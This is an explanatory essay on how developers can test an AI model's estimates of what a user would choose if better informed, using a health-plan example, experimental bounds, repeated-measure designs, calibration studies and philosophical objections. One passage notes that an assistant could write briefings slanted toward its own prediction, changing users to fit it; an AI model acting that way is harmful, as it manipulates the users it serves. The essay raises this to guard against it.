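Even a model trained on the answers of well-briefed people needs to be tested, and an ordinary experiment can test it only in part. Suppose a developer shows the total yearly cost of each health plan to a randomly chosen half of a large group of users. Plan B is chosen by 40% of the users who don't see the totals and 55% of those who do, so seeing the totals raises B's share by 15 percentage points. But each user chose only once, so the results don't show which users' choices the totals changed, or even how many.

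### What group averages leave open

Suppose we could see what each of 100 users would choose with and without the totals. Let s be the number who would switch from A to B once shown the totals, and r the number who would switch from B to A.

| | A with the totals | B with the totals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without the totals | 60 − s | s | 60 |
| B without the totals | r | 40 − r | 40 |
| All | 45 | 55 | 100 |

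The possible values follow in three steps:

1. The second column has to add up to 55, so s + 40 − r = 55, which means s = r + 15.
2. The smallest possible r is 0. The largest is 40, because only 40 people choose B without the totals.
3. So s lies between 15 and 55, and the number who change at all, s + r, lies between 15 and 95.

The experiment would give the same result in two extreme cases. In one, 15 people switch from A to B and everyone else keeps their choice. In the other, all 40 people who would have picked B switch to A, and 55 of the 60 who would have picked A switch to B.

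Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that bounds of this kind are the tightest the data allow, so a larger experiment would not narrow them. But the true value would be at either extreme only in an unusual population, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out, and it is probably in between.

Knowing more about the users narrows the range. For example, if half of them take medicine regularly, the developer can work out the bounds for each half separately.

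| Users | B without the totals | B with the totals | Go from B to A | Go from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take regular medicine | 30% | 90% | 0% to 10% | 60% to 70% |
| Take none | 50% | 20% | 30% to 50% | 0% to 20% |
| Everyone | 40% | 55% | 15% to 30% | 30% to 45% |

The overall percentages are the same as before, but the share of people who change their choice now lies between 45% and 75%. Kallus showed that this range narrows to a single value only in special cases, such as when everyone in each group of similar people would make the same choice once informed.

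A developer can also reduce the range to a single figure by assuming that the yearly totals never move anyone from B to A. Exactly 15% of users would then switch to B. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) describes a general version of this assumption as plausible when two treatments differ only in strength or in how people receive them. The assumption might hold for a briefing about an expensive medicine, because the briefing gives nobody a reason to leave B. It fails for the yearly totals, which show healthy users that A is cheaper.

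In the worst case, group data doesn't help estimate how a treatment would affect a single person. A theorem in *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows this with scores that are spread evenly from 0 to 1, both with and without a treatment. The treatment either leaves everyone's score the same or flips it, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. An experiment that measures each person once gives identical results in both cases, even with unlimited data. If a person scores 0.9 under one condition, the guess that minimizes the worst possible error about their score under the other is 0.5.

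### Asking the same person twice

A within-subject design replaces these ranges with counts. If 22 of 100 users switch from A to B after seeing the totals and 7 switch from B to A, then s is 22 and r is 7. Some of those 29 would have changed their answer if they were simply asked again, so the developer still needs a control group. Another drawback is that people may want their second answer to look consistent with their first.

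Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared the two designs in six studies and found that they tended to give the same results. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six political experiments with 13,163 US adults, in which asking people beforehand shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average. At that rate, a true shift of 15 points would appear as 12. In the experiment most like an assistant's briefing, some participants learned that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget. Asking first reduced the effect of this fact by between 12% and 39% across three samples, though the difference was statistically significant in only one.

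Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because it roughly halved the statistical uncertainty.

Asking for people's opinions first can also exaggerate the effect of information. In *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (2023), Americans read that letting the government negotiate drug prices could limit access to new medicines. Support for negotiation fell by 23 percentage points in a comparison of separate groups, but by 51 points among people who had already given their opinion. People may take the repeated question as an invitation to change their minds. Nobody knows whether asking first would exaggerate or understate the effect for a choice of health plan, so a developer should inform an extra group without asking for a first choice, as the lightbulb researchers did.

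Passing a statistical test for such distortions is weak evidence that there are none. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, took data from a study in which each person answered two versions of a question, one after the other. They added an artificial distortion of 0.20 points, on a three-point scale, to the second answers of people who had seen the versions in one of the two orders. The usual test failed to detect it. Liu and Zhang recommend working out how large a distortion would have to be to overturn the conclusion, and arguing that the real one is probably smaller.

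### Checks on nearby choices

Asking a user the same question before and after a briefing shows what they choose after that particular briefing. A developer can test estimates of a better-informed choice in several ways, but each test measures something close to that choice, so the developer must assume how the two are related.

| Check | What the developer observes | Assumption needed to go further |
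|---|---|---|
| Predict, then inform | The choice after one briefing | More information would not reverse it |
| Hold back a fact | The change when the user learns that fact | Untested facts affect users in similar ways |
| Ask about regret | The user's opinion after the outcome | Regret comes from missing information, not bad luck |
| Compare methods | Whether the estimates agree | The methods make different mistakes |
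| Measure calibration | How often predictions at each confidence level are right | Confidence is equally reliable for choices nobody observes |

The most direct check is to have the assistant record its estimate before the user reads a briefing with the relevant information and chooses again. The developer then compares the estimate with the new choice. An assistant that passes can predict what similar users choose after a similar briefing.

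The score should be compared with a baseline. Suppose 100 users ask for A, and 30 of them switch to B after the briefing. Predicting that nobody will switch is right for 70 users. An assistant that names 30 likely switchers, and is right about 20 of them, makes 80 correct predictions. Its accuracy is 80%, but that is only 10 percentage points better than the baseline.

Predicting the average effect is a separate task from predicting how individuals differ. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, digital twins predicted the wrong direction for the average effect, but their predictions tracked individual differences better than in any of the other experiments.

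Whoever writes the briefing should not see the prediction, because an assistant that predicts the user would choose B could then write a briefing that favours B. This is an example of Sharadin's concern that a system can change people to fit its predictions.

Nobody seems to have run the full test on a personal decision like this one. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) reports that digital twins beat other models at predicting how effective each person would find a health message, such as one about quitting smoking. But a person can rate a message highly and keep smoking. Pohl and colleagues' study of Reddit comments came closer to the full test because models had to predict people's second answers. The models did poorly.

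### Holding back a fact

The assistant can't tell a user everything, so it also matters whether it can predict the effect of facts the user hasn't heard. To test this, a developer can prepare a briefing of ten facts, for example, and leave out one at random for each user. The user chooses, the assistant predicts how the missing fact will affect that choice, and the user then learns the fact and chooses again. Users must learn the missing fact before their decision becomes final, or the test would harm them.

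Success across many users and facts would show that the assistant can predict the effect of one more fact from this list. To apply the result to facts outside the list, the developer has to assume that those facts affect choices in much the same way. This is doubtful, because the list contains only facts that somebody thought of. The manufacturer's discount, for example, couldn't be held back for a test if nobody had heard of it.

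The effects of facts also don't simply add up. The discount matters a great deal to a user who knows the medicine costs $4,000, but hardly at all to one who assumes it costs $20. Predicting how each of ten facts would affect someone who already knows the other nine therefore doesn't show how all ten would affect someone who knows none of them.

### Regret

Asking users months later whether they regret their choice is an unreliable check, because by then they know what happened and may regret bad luck rather than a lack of information. Suppose 100 users know that they each have a 30% chance of needing the $4,000 medicine, and sensibly choose A for its lower expected cost. Thirty of them then fall ill and pay $2,060 more than they would have paid on B. If those 30 regret their choice, a developer who counts regret as error will conclude that A was wrong for 30% of users, although all 100 made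 an informed choice.

If the assistant had steered everyone to B instead, the 70 who stayed healthy would have paid $1,440 more than necessary, and more people might have had regrets.

A lack of regret is weak evidence too. Users who chose A may never find out how B would have turned out, and people readily defend choices they didn't make, as the card-trick experiments showed. Regret was better evidence in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment because luck didn't affect whether a product met the customer's requirement.

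A developer could reduce both problems by showing users the totals for both plans and asking, "Knowing only what you could have found out in January, would you choose the same plan again?" Users may still find it hard to set aside what happened. If they say yes, they still endorse their choice after living with it, which is close to the retrospective standard that Mansbridge proposed for voters.

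### When methods agree

Suppose a hypothetical question, the choices of informed proxies and a digital twin all point to plan B. If each method is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that B is correct rises to about 98% (0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³)).

The mistakes may well not be independent. For example, all three methods might use the $4,000 list price when this user would pay $1,500. Suppose a shared error like this makes all three wrong in 10% of cases, while each method is still right 80% of the time overall and their mistakes are independent in the remaining cases. When all three agree, they are then right only about 86% of the time. Adding a fourth and fifth method with the same flaw would never raise this above 90%, even though agreement among five methods would look more convincing.

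Methods built on language models are especially likely to share errors, since the models learn from much of the same text. A developer who uses one model to simulate the user, another to estimate the informed choice and a third to judge the result may have closer to one independent check than three. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. For example, hidden differences between people can distort a proxy estimate, while a false belief can distort the answer to a hypothetical question. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because it shows that at least one of the methods is wrong.

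### Calibration and asking the user

An assistant's estimates are calibrated if those it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. The developer can measure calibration only on choices that people eventually make, such as their choices after a briefing. Measuring it also takes a lot of data, because even with 100 estimates at 80% confidence, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

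Calibration offers a sensible rule for when to stop guessing, but it doesn't make an estimate useful on its own. If 60% of users choose B after a briefing, an assistant that gives every user a 60% chance of choosing B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them.

Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, tested such a rule on 88 paid online survey workers. Each worker answered 25 questions about themselves and then three short surveys on subjects such as crime, health and terrorism. A twin built on GPT-4o predicted their answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. The twin answered for the worker when its confidence, measured as the probability the model gave to the number it chose, was above 75%, and otherwise left the question to the worker. As a check, workers also answered the questions the twin had taken, before seeing its answers.

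| Questions | Share | Average confidence | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin answered | 51.1% | 88.8% | 0.97 |
| Twin deferred to the worker | 48.9% | 51.0% | 1.47 |
| All | 100% | 70.4% | 1.22 |

The twin's confidence was informative, because its errors were about a third smaller on the questions it kept, but the twin was also overconfident. An answer on a seven-point scale can be off by at most six points, so if the twin had been exactly right 88.8% of the time, its average error could not have exceeded 0.67. Its average error was 0.97, so it was exactly right at most 84% of the time. If a typical miss was two points, it was exactly right only about half the time.

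Deferring worked for Chan and colleagues because the workers knew their own opinions. A health plan user who has never heard the price of their medicine will repeat "A" with complete confidence. An assistant that is unsure of the informed choice should therefore give the user the relevant facts before asking.

### Approval of the estimate

Asking a user "I think you'd prefer plan B if you knew more. Is that right?" may itself persuade them, so their answer shouldn't replace these tests. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people reported their beliefs before and after seeing an AI's response, and the belief stayed exactly the same in only 22.1% of cases.

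Suppose an estimate has a 70% chance of being right. If 90% of users approve of a correct estimate and 75% approve of an incorrect one, a user's approval raises that chance to only about 74%. To test how informative approval is, a developer could randomly split similar users into two groups and give both the same supporting facts. The developer would ask one group to approve an estimate that they would choose A, and the other to approve an estimate that they would choose B. If most people in both groups said yes, their approval would be very weak evidence that an estimate is right.

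Users are also bad at recognizing when their own opinions have changed. In three of their experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their opinion had changed since earlier in the survey. Among those whose answers had changed, 39.1% correctly reported the direction of the change, 50.0% reported no change, and 10.9% reported the wrong direction. Some of the changes may have been too small to notice, but a user who sincerely says "I'd have picked B anyway" may still be wrong.

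### Is there always an answer to find?

All these checks assume that the user has a definite informed choice. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that an individual's counterfactual outcome is a well-defined target only if we assume it is a fixed quantity. If a user's answer varies each time they are asked, the assistant can estimate only the probability of each answer.

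The order of the facts may also matter. A user who hears about the $4,000 price first may be alarmed, choose B and give the discount little weight. The same user might have chosen A and ignored the list price if they had heard about the discount first. Five facts can be presented in 120 orders, and if some lead to A and others to B, the facts alone don't determine the informed choice. A developer can fix the order as one of the conditions of the choice, or try several orders on similar users and report how often they choose each plan. Such a trial can show that order matters, but not for which users, because each user can hear the facts for the first time only once.

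In other cases, information doesn't settle the choice because neither option is better. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they differ in kind and are close in overall value but not exactly equal. Someone choosing between careers in medicine and philosophy may be in this position. An extra $50 a year would decide between two exactly equal jobs, but it wouldn't decide this choice. Chang thinks people can settle such a choice by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. Until they do, an assistant that reports their "informed choice" is making one up. Their later behaviour won't reveal the mistake, because someone who has committed to medicine acts just like someone who preferred it all along.

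### Can one person be fully informed?

In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a more basic difficulty for the theory that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself with full information. Sobel asked how one person could know all the lives they might lead, given that people can fully understand some lives only by living them. If the informed self lives them one after another, each life affects how it experiences the next. Someone with long experience of the modern world can't find out what it is like to be an Amish person who has known only Amish life. If the self instead forgets each life before starting the next, it has to recall them all at the end, and we have no idea how anyone would react to that.

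Rosati objected that full information would change the person who received it. How people interpret a fact depends on their temperament and concerns, and a self able to appreciate every fact might be so unlike the user that the user would have no reason to accept its judgment.

Some defenders of the theory, such as Peter Railton, reply that the informed self should say what it would want for the user in the user's actual position, not what it would want for itself. This helps when their needs differ, but it still requires a single informed self to give the advice. An assistant can avoid the problem more easily by making a less ambitious estimate, such as what the user would choose after seeing two yearly totals. Seeing those totals doesn't require living several lives, and it probably leaves the user's character intact. The objections have more force when the choice is about how to live.

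### Choices that must be lived to be understood

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they can't learn any other way, and that some also change what people care about. Becoming a parent may do both. If so, a person deciding whether to have a child can't know what parenthood would be worth to them, however well they are briefed.

Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, replies that people know a good deal about parenthood before they try it, because they have met parents, looked after children and had similar experiences. They can also consider money and morality. They lack only knowledge of exactly how being a parent feels. Paul accepts that people can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, even though most don't know exactly how that feels. Friedman asks why partial knowledge should be enough for that preference but not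 for a choice about having children. Paul answers that a choice based on other people's reports, instead of one's own imagination, would be inauthentic. Friedman finds it hard to see what is inauthentic about acting on a deep and lasting wish for a child, wherever the wish came from.

Villiger doubts that an AI could predict how someone would value being a parent. A prediction based on the reports of similar people who became parents would reflect those people's values. The person's own record, such as how many baby videos they watch, contains nothing about being a parent. Even a perfect prediction would leave open how to weigh the person's present wants against the wants they would acquire.

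These arguments weaken some estimates more than others. Deciding whether to have a child after hearing from 50 parents and seeing the likely costs is a fairly ordinary informed choice, and a developer could test a prediction of it by arranging the conversations. It is harder to test a prediction of what the person would choose if they already knew what being a parent is like, because they can learn that only by becoming one. If they are then glad they did, they may be glad only because parenthood changed them.
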